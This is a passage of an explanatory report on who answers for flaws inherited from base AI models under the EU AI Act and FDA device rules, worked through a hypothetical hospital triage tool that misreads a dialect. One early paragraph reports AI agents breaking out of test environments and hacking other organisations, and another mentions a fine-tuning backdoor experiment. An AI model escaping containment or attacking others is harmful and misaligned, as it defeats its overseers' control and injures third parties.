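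Enforcement has come closest to addressing documentation with the public training summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the summary. Many others had published very little. These requests concern authors' and publishers' rights more than the needs of fine-tuners, although a better summary would help both groups.

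The more prominent cases are about security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission had so far only sent questions and begun to assess the replies. None of these accounts describes a fine, or a case about what a developer told the companies that build on its model.

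Such a case could start with a complaint through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which lets companies report a model provider they think has broken Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. The software firm could easily show that it had received no documentation, or no answer to a question, but it would find it much harder to show that the developer knew about the dialect flaw and left it out of the documentation. If the open-source exemption applied, there would be no breach of duty (b) to report.

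### Is there a duty to repair?

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 obliges a base-model developer to repair an ordinary flaw. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. A developer that accurately described the dialect problem but never fixed it would still have met its duty to inform.

Article 55 comes closer, since it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must take corrective action if such a risk becomes unacceptable, for example by restricting use, adding safeguards or taking the model off the market. They don't necessarily have to change the model's parameters, so a fine-tuner's copy could still have the same flaw.

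The European Commission can also require measures to reduce risk and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Withdrawal works well for a hosted model but does little about copies people have already downloaded, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

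## When do EU duties pass to the fine-tuner or deployer?

Fine-tuners almost never take over the base-model developer's duties under the EU AI Act, because the European Commission expects this to happen only after a very large amount of further training. However, a company that sells a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system, including inherited flaws, even if it did very little training. A hospital or employer that uses the system has lighter duties, unless it changes the system so much that it becomes the provider.

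### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it normally treats a fine-tuner as a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

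At six operations per parameter per token, the figures in the patient-message case are:

- Original training: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- A third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The software firm is far below the threshold for becoming a provider. The model has the same number of parameters at both stages, so the rule here amounts to comparing the number of training tokens. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or go through its own data 50,000 times.

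A fine-tuner may not know how much compute the developer used, and the developer doesn't have to tell it. If it can't reasonably estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25).
- About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

The software firm would be about 7,000 times below the second of these. The fallback can be stricter than the main rule. For example, a company that fine-tuned the same base model with 10^23 FLOP would be a provider only if it could not work out the original compute.

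The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data require more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on adapting models. Cursor's Composer 2 may already have reached it. If only about a quarter of the model's compute came from the base model, as a Cursor employee said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 is on the EU market, Cursor probably counts as the provider of a modified model.

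Far less training than the threshold can introduce a serious flaw, such as the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. The threshold is only indicative, so a fine-tuner who changes a model drastically with little training could in principle become a provider. But the European Commission writes in its FAQ that it expects fine-tuners to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Even above the threshold, a fine-tuner would not normally have to document inherited flaws. Its documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. This is sensible if the developer has documented the rest. But if the base model falls under the open-source exemption, the developer may not have given other companies any documentation for the fine-tuner to add to.

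A fine-tuner that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties of Article 55. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks.

A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If a customer builds the model into a system for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider, presumably for the whole model. The customer would then have to document training data it had never seen, which could run to 15 trillion tokens.

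The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as it gains experience, but no revision seems to have appeared. The Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still had the original text in May 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has since explained in an FAQ how duties may shift with the level of modification and control over the resulting system. The FAQ refines the compute test somewhat but does not replace it.

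### Who updates the documentation below the threshold?

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, identifies a gap in these rules. It points out that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, but if the fine-tuner is not a provider, possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation. This could defeat the purpose of the Act's transparency rules.

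Orrick takes the Commission's silence to mean that the original developer remains responsible, even for changes someone else made. The developer would then need information from its fine-tuners, which the Act does not oblige them to give. Orrick recommends that developers use their contracts to require fine-tuners to share this information, allow audits, and compensate the developer for any fines they cause.

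That may work for a hosted model with paying customers, but it works badly for open-weight models, whose developers often don't know who their fine-tuners are. A developer whose licence restricts modification may also lose its open-source exemption, although the Commission allows some narrow safety restrictions. A regulator seems unlikely to hold a developer to account for thousands of modifications the developer didn't know about, so the documentation would probably stay as it was.

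The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

The Commission does not seem to have answered Orrick directly, but its FAQ defends the high threshold in general terms, on the grounds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Another law firm, CMS, accepts the result. According to its *General-purpose AI models*, a company that does only modest fine-tuning is the provider of its AI system and has no additional duties as a provider of the model. CMS recommends that such a company record why it is below the threshold and mitigate the limitations of the model it uses.

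This partly answers Orrick's objection. If the product is high-risk, the rules for AI systems require separate tests and documentation, no matter how little compute the fine-tuner used. But a homework app that inherits a political slant is probably not high-risk, so the gap remains in that case.

### Who becomes the provider of a high-risk system?

The one-third rule concerns models. Different tests decide who is the provider of a high-risk system, and compute plays no part in them.

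The hospital's product is probably high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, and the product may also be a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The software firm built the system and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider under the Act's ordinary definition.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose. The table applies these rules to the hospital.

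| What the hospital does | Provider of the high-risk system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the firm's product as instructed | The software firm | The hospital is only a deployer |
| Puts its own name on the product | The hospital | Rebranding, though a contract can divide the work differently |
| Retrains the product on its own messages, in a way that the firm did not plan for and that affects compliance | The hospital | Substantial modification |
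| Sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank patients' messages | The hospital | New, high-risk purpose |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

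Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and uses the system to decide on promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, although this may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups.

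In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor replaces the base model with a newer version. The vendor's product may then lose the flaws it inherited from the old model but gain others that nobody has looked for. The vendor remains the provider, but if the change counts as substantial, it may require a new conformity assessment, as the European Commission explains in a separate FAQ.

In both examples, whether the duties pass depends on what the initial assessment covered. A vendor that defines its product broadly and plans for a wide range of changes will remain responsible for more of them, so its customers are less likely to become providers by accident.

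General-purpose assistants create a similar problem because they have no initial assessment to compare with. A hospital that connects an assistant to its message queue and acts on how it ranks the messages has clearly given it a new purpose. A nurse who asks the same assistant to summarize one long message probably has not, but many uses fall between these two. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

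A flaw can also spread between systems even when nobody has made a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. An update that improves the first system may make the second less reliable, because its maker tested it with the old estimates.

### The duty to disclose known limitations

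When one of these changes creates a new provider, the company that first sold the system is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still help its successor. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, spells out what this help includes where relevant:

- Technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies.
- Information about "known limitations and failure modes".
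- Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This duty is much more explicit than the Article 53 duty to give companies a good understanding of a model. A company that knew its system misread a dialect could hardly leave that out of a list of known failure modes, but the duty covers only failures the company knows about.

The initial provider can also avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so any cautious company that doesn't want high-risk customers has good reason to include one. A customer that ignores the restriction takes on a provider's duties without a right to the initial provider's help.

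The duty also falls on providers of systems, not suppliers of models. Under the Act, a model is only a component and needs an addition, such as a user interface, to become a system. The developer in the patient-message case released a model, and the software firm built the first system from it, so there was no initial system provider. Even if the developer knew about the dialect flaw, this part of Article 25 would not require it to tell the firm.

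If the firm had instead adapted the developer's finished chat assistant, the developer would have had to disclose the flaw, unless it had opted out. This distinction is hard to justify, because a company that builds on a bare model needs to know about its flaws at least as much as one that adapts an assistant, which may already have filters and other safeguards.

### The written agreement with suppliers

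Model suppliers come under a different paragraph of Article 25. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such an agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-source base model may therefore still need an agreement with the software firm, even if it is exempt from giving the firm documentation under Article 53.

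Developers of narrower open-source models have fewer duties. A model that can only read chest X-rays is probably not general-purpose, so its developer would owe neither Article 53 information nor a written agreement. Recital 89 only encourages such developers to publish model cards and similar documentation.

The agreement rule seems hard to apply to downloads. The software firm took the weights from a public website, and the developer may never have heard of the firm. The firm can ask for an agreement, but the Act doesn't specify what should happen if the developer doesn't reply. An open-source licence is arguably a written agreement, but a standard licence doesn't set out what the developer will disclose about dialects.

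Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a narrow reading under which suppliers would have duties only if they had a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that knowingly accepted such a use, for example by marketing its model to hospitals. Information would otherwise pass along the chain of existing contracts. For example, a firm that rents a model through a cloud company would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer.

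This would make the rule much easier to apply to hosted models, since a system provider may be unable to identify every supplier further up the supply chain. But it would leave the developer of a downloaded model with no duty to the software firm. That fits badly with lawmakers' decision to keep open-source general-purpose models within the rule, because companies can use most of them without an individual contract. Article 25 also has no opt-out for model suppliers like the one for system providers.

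Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. CERRE says these companies are not responsible for the content. However, some of them supply AI to other businesses and would benefit from a narrow rule.

It is also uncertain whether a supplier would face a fine for refusing an agreement. The original Act set fines for breaches of the main duties of high-risk providers and deployers, but did not list Article 25 among them. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable. That was a negotiating position, and the final Act may not include such fines.

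Official guidance might settle some of these questions. The Commission plans separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small firms that lack the bargaining power to write their own.

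### What must the system provider test?

The software firm's strongest duties come from the requirements for high-risk systems. These apply to the finished system, so they cover flaws introduced by either the firm or the base-model developer.

Article 9 requires the provider to continuously identify, assess and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A firm that builds a medical product on a language model can foresee that some patients will write in dialect, and should know that language models often handle dialects unequally.

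Article 10 requires training, validation and test datasets to be relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider must also check them for bias and gaps. If the hospital's patients use a dialect missing from the firm's test messages, the test set does not represent them well.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The technical documentation must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. This documentation rule is probably the most useful one for finding the dialect flaw, because a firm that had to report 70 percent accuracy for dialect speakers could not rely on an overall figure of 94.5 percent.

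The firm still has to decide which groups to test, and it may not think of dialect. It could also state in its instructions that nobody has validated the product for that dialect, and tell the hospital to have a nurse read messages written in it. That might be reasonable if the hospital can reliably recognise those messages. But the firm would have to consider the foreseeable risk that busy staff would ignore the instruction.

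Schnurr acknowledges that the provider can in principle test the final system's performance independently, but information from the supplier would help it decide where to look and trace the cause of poor results. The table lists some of the information Schnurr suggests suppliers could share, and what it might mean in the patient-message case. These items are Schnurr's proposals and don't come from the Act.

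| System provider's duty | Information from the supplier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, risks already identified, countermeasures, scope of testing | The developer never tested the model on medical messages |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and quality of the data, known gaps, results of bias tests | The training data contain very little of the dialect |
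| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Average performance, variation between contexts, likely causes of errors, vulnerabilities | The model did badly on a dialect test |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | New risks and limitations, updates | The developer discovers the flaw a year after release |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents in other systems built on the same model | Another hospital misses an emergency |

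If suppliers shared all this, the firm would know far more than an ordinary model card would tell it. However, Schnurr would let suppliers refuse requests that aren't necessary for a specific duty, to protect them from having to answer many speculative questions. This is a fair concern for a developer with thousands of customers, but the exception might also let the developer refuse a general request for all known weaknesses, which a firm needs to make when it doesn't yet suspect a particular flaw.

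Schnurr proposes combining requests with information that suppliers send unprompted, especially when they change a model or discover a new risk. Suppliers could publish harmless information and share sensitive test results under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive details could go to a regulator or trusted third party instead of the system provider. This last option would be a mistake for dialect results, because a regulator might learn that the model was unsafe for some patients while the company selling it to hospitals did not.

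### The deployer's duties to monitor, report and suspend

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works, but not to repeat the firm's tests. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

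These duties help only if the hospital can see a pattern in the system's mistakes. Of every 10,000 messages, about 200 would be in the dialect, and the system would rank 60 of those wrongly, along with about 490 of the other 9,800. Dialect speakers would account for 11 percent of the mistakes but only 2 percent of the messages. The hospital would notice this only if it recorded both the mistakes and the dialect, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require it to compare mistakes by dialect.

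A hospital that has reorganised its staff around the ranking may also struggle to suspend the system, because nurses would suddenly have to read every message. It therefore needs a fallback plan before it discovers a flaw.

Once the hospital reports an incident, the software firm must report it to the authorities if it is serious, investigate, and take corrective action. The Act places no separate duty on the base-model developer to help with the investigation, so, as Schnurr points out, any such duty has to come from the written agreement under Article 25. The firm also has no clear duty to tell the developer what it found, so other firms that built on the same model might never hear about the flaw.

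Schnurr suggests a shared industry database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a fine-tuner could check for reports about its base model even if the model's developer did not know the fine-tuner existed.

### When the high-risk rules start

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the amended Act's two start dates: 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

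The Commission had wanted the rules to start once technical standards and other compliance tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies therefore know the compliance dates but may not know exactly what they must do to comply.

The software firm has until December 2027 to comply if the hospital's product is high-risk because it counts as emergency triage, or until August 2028 if it is high-risk only as a medical device. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for such products where other safety laws give equal or better protection. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.

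Products already in use may remain exempt from the rules for longer. Under the original timetable, most high-risk systems on the market before the start date came under the rules only if someone significantly modified them later. Systems intended for public authorities had a separate deadline. If the new dates work the same way, a private hospital could keep using an older product with the dialect flaw after 2028, and the software firm would not have to run the new tests until it made a significant change.

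## What does the FDA expect of a device maker that uses someone else's model?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects a medical device maker to show that its whole product is safe and effective, including any base model that someone else trained. The base model's developer has no matching duty to tell the device maker about flaws it knows of. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a scheme that would let developers give the agency this information in confidence, but has not adopted one.

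The EU's high-risk rules also make the seller of the finished system responsible for it. In the US, however, some software that influences medical decisions does not count as a device.

### When is software a medical device?

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it contains. A developer that releases a language model for general use has not given it a medical purpose, but the software firm in the patient-message case gives its product one by selling it to sort patients by urgency. The FDA's quality rules also exempt companies that make only components of devices. A developer that advertised its model for triage would have a weaker argument that it falls outside device regulation.

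In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four tests, all of which the software must pass to fall outside the definition of a device:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
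- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its approach to the third test in January 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the previous guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall for industry, gives the example of software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway. The FDA would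 still regulate the same software if it handled acute back pain after an injury, because the professional might not have time to review its advice.

The patient-message product is probably a device. It analyses written symptoms, so it passes the first two tests, but it is likely to fail the fourth. A nurse can check how the product ranked a message only after opening it, and a low ranking delays that even when the symptom is urgent, such as chest pain. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that detects stroke or sepsis from patient information and alerts a professional. Deoras also pointed out at the town hall that the law does not explicitly exclude software that prioritises patient information. If the product gave its advice directly to patients, it would also fail the third test.

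A language model can pass the fourth test if it gives the professional enough information to review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on and what the clinical validation found. The software firm could describe its own 100 million tokens of training data, but not the other 15 trillion tokens used to train the model.

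The FDA does not review a product before sale if it passes all four tests, so the agency won't check whether the product's base model performs poorly for some patients. The new policy on single answers increases the number of products sold without this review. Professionals are supposed to have the time and information to reject these products' advice, which reduces the danger. But a nurse who reviews the reasons for one ranking may not notice that the product treats a whole group of patients differently.

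### Which guidance applies to a borrowed model?

FDA guidance isn't binding, so a company can use another approach that complies with the law. Most companies follow the guidance anyway because FDA staff use it when they review applications.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | Draft of January 2025 | Data, performance in subgroups, bias, model description, monitoring |
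| Predetermined change control plans for AI software | Final, August 2025 | Advance authorisation of specified changes |
| Off-the-shelf software | Final, last revised in 2023 | Components whose development the device maker does not control |
| Generative AI discussion paper | Open questions, not guidance | Outside developers' updates and confidential files about base models |

The January 2025 draft is the most relevant to inherited flaws, but the FDA doesn't seem to have finished it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the second-priority B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* counts 48 submissions to the FDA about the draft, including some from people who wanted it limited to more advanced types of AI.

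In the draft, the FDA asks for a risk assessment and descriptions of the device, its model and the data. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* adds that an appendix includes an example model card. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA also expects makers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early, and monitor the device after sale for drift, a gradual change in performance.

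Validation across populations is the most useful of these for a fine-tuner, because it doesn't require access to the base model's training data. But the firm would have to collect extra dialect messages for the test. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 20 in the dialect, and if the model's true accuracy on these were 70 percent, the measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere between 50 and 90 percent.

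According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA specifically asked for comments on whether its draft guidance said enough about generative AI, which produces new text or images.

The FDA first issued its guidance on off-the-shelf software in 1999, with products such as operating systems in mind. It covers generally available software that a device maker uses without complete control over the software's life cycle. That description fits a downloaded base model well. The maker should identify the exact version, explain why it is suitable, assess what happens if it fails, and test it in the device.

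For higher-risk devices, the FDA also wants assurance that the software's developer used sound methods, preferably from an audit. If an audit is impossible and the remaining risk is serious, the component may be unsuitable. A large AI developer is unlikely to let a small software firm audit its training, so the firm would have to argue that its own tests and safeguards had reduced the risk enough. That argument is harder to make for a language model than for an operating system because nobody can list all the inputs the model might receive.

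### What if the supplier offers no contract?

Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rule for device makers has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. A maker must choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, check them in proportion to the risk the component poses, and verify what it receives. Where applicable, it must get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before making a change that affects those requirements. If the maker learns of a change, it must work out whether the change affects the device.

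A downloaded model may come with no such agreement. The rule refers to purchasing, which doesn't quite describe a free download, but a maker could hardly argue that a component needs no checks because it was free.

The software firm still has several options:

- Keep its own copy of the weights and record a digital fingerprint of the file, so that the model can't change without the firm's knowledge.
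- Treat the missing training data as a risk, and run more tests on groups that the data may have neglected.
- Exclude untested uses in the labelling, or have nurses read low-ranked messages within a fixed time.
- Choose another base model with better documentation.

Saving the weights protects the firm from unannounced changes but does not fix flaws already in the model. If the developer never tested the dialect, the extra tests deal with those flaws better than a contract would. A contract is more useful when the developer knows about a flaw that the firm would not think to look for.

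### Planned and unannounced changes

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan for the device, the maker can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

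The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The software firm might plan to retrain its model every year on new messages. It could promise to test each version on 500 messages from each of several patient groups, and release only those that recognise at least 90 percent of the urgent messages in every group. If somebody later discovered the dialect problem, the firm might be able to add dialect messages to the training data under the plan and release the repaired version quickly.

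Switching to a new base model would be much harder to plan for. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these plans cover predefined changes, while changes to generative AI systems are difficult to specify in advance. A maker could argue that it only needs to specify the tests a new base model must pass. This works for flaws the tests cover, but tests written for the old base model could miss new flaws in its replacement.

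The host of a model may change it without asking the device maker. Cobbe and colleagues found that standard contracts often reserve this right. The device maker could then be selling a changed device that the FDA had never reviewed, and it would still have to decide whether the change needed a new submission.

The FDA has not settled what it expects of these makers. It asks in its August 2026 discussion paper how they should detect and evaluate changes to outside models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hall Render advises makers to review their arrangements for fixed versions, audit rights, notice of updates and contingency plans. A fixed version probably gives the most protection of these, but only until the host withdraws it.

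A maker can also send the same test messages to the model every night and compare the results. For example, a version of the patient-message product might use a hosted model that initially ranks 95 percent of messages correctly, both overall and in the dialect. If an update then lowered its accuracy on the dialect to 70 percent, a random set of 1,000 test messages would show about five more errors than the usual 50, which the firm could easily mistake for ordinary variation in the model's answers. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were in the dialect, the set would show about 50 more errors, and the firm would notice the next morning.

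### What did the advisory committee discuss?

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices over their whole life cycle. In a summary for the meeting, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate these products. Committee members wanted makers to be open about the data behind a model and how well it works for different patients. They also stressed monitoring after sale, since a device that works well in one hospital may do worse in another.

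In November 2025 the committee turned to digital mental health devices. It considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating adults with depression, then versions for wider use. Much of the discussion concerned clinical evidence, how the chatbot should respond to suicidal users, and when a human should step in. These safeguards depend partly on the base model, because a chatbot may inherit that model's way of responding to a person in crisis. But the committee only advises, and its two meetings produced no rules on what a base-model developer must disclose.

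### The 2026 discussion paper and master files

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the key guidance took several years, but the FDA had authorised the first change control plans by 2020, well before it issued guidance on them. Makers may therefore first learn what the FDA thinks about borrowed models from its decisions on individual products.

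The paper describes risk in terms of how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The patient-message product would probably rate fairly high on both. It doesn't treat anyone, but it directs a nurse's attention, and a wrong ranking could be fatal.

The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A maker would first test its device on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in realistic conditions. One method is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal work without affecting care. The software firm could have its product rank a hospital's messages for a few months while nurses worked as usual. This could expose the dialect flaw before it harmed any patient, if the firm compared the results by dialect.

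These tests would apply to the finished device, not to the base model alone. This makes sense because fine-tuning can change which flaws a model has, but it leaves the device maker to find those flaws. MedTech Dive reports that the maker and the FDA may not know how an outside model works.

The FDA's suggested remedy is a Foundation Model Device Master File ("foundation model" is the FDA's term for a base model). A developer could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, the file might include:

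- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and failure modes
- results on health benchmarks and for subgroups
- safety guardrails, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs

Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug capsules. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how it makes its gel capsules, but the FDA needs that information to assess a drug that uses them.

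This list is better than anything the EU requires developers to give companies that build on their models, because it expressly mentions failure modes and subgroup results. But the information would go to the FDA, and the device maker might never see it. If the file recorded poor results on the dialect, an FDA reviewer who saw the connection could ask the software firm, without revealing why, to test the dialect.

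A developer also needs a reason to submit a voluntary file. A company that sells access to its model might submit one to attract medical customers. The developer of a free open-weight model would gain little and might fear lawsuits over the flaws recorded in the file. The file would not authorise the model for medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

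The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for a device with too many possible inputs to test. But if the monitoring tracked only average performance, the dialect's speakers would face the added uncertainty without much protection in return.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it, since a doctor may review the output later. This is fair for a tool that prepares questions for an appointment, but less convincing when a patient acts on advice no doctor has reviewed, because a patient has little chance of recognising an inherited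 flaw.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to test devices on specific tasks and identify where they do not perform reliably, instead of certifying a general "competency". This seems right for inherited flaws, because a model could pass a broad medical examination written in standard English and still misread the dialect.

The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to adopt these ideas. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the master file compulsory and impose duties on developers that don't make devices.

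### The patient-message case, from submission to recall

To sell its product in the US, the software firm would probably have to show that the product was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If there was no comparable device, the firm could ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo process. Either way, it would submit its risk assessment, test results and labelling. A reviewer might ask how the product performed for different groups of patients, but could also accept a breakdown by age, sex and race that didn't reveal the dialect flaw.

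Suppose the FDA authorises the product, and a patient who described chest pain in the dialect dies after waiting in the routine queue. If the hospital learns that the product may have contributed, it must report the death to the FDA and the firm within 10 working days. The firm must investigate and send its own report within 30 days, or within 5 working days if it has to act urgently to prevent serious harm to others.

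The hospital may not suspect the software. It might blame the delay on a busy shift, especially if this was the first such case it had noticed.

If the firm does find the flaw, it can update the model or tell hospitals to have nurses read every message in the dialect. Both are corrections, which the FDA can classify as recalls even though the product stays in use. If a correction is meant to reduce a risk to health, the firm must report it within 10 working days of starting it.

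The recall would cover the firm's product but not the base model. A second company might sell a triage tool with the same base model and flaw, and it would not learn of the flaw unless it read about the recall and recognised the connection. The base model's developer has no duty to warn that company. Master files could help, because the FDA would know which applications referred to the same file and could ask those makers to check their devices.

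### Has the FDA authorised a device built on a general-purpose model?

None of these accounts names an authorised device built on another company's general-purpose model. In 2025 the FDA cleared Aidoc software that uses a foundation model to flag rib fractures on scans, but Aidoc had built that model itself for medical work.

It is hard to be sure that no such device exists, because the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices relies on publicly available information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If a maker has not publicly disclosed its base model, readers cannot identify it from the list. The January 2025 draft includes an example of a public summary with a model card, which would be a natural place to name the base model.

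Hospitals can also adapt base models for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The rules would also need to cover inherited flaws, because a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model knows no more about its training data than a company does.

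### What must the hospital check under Section 1557?

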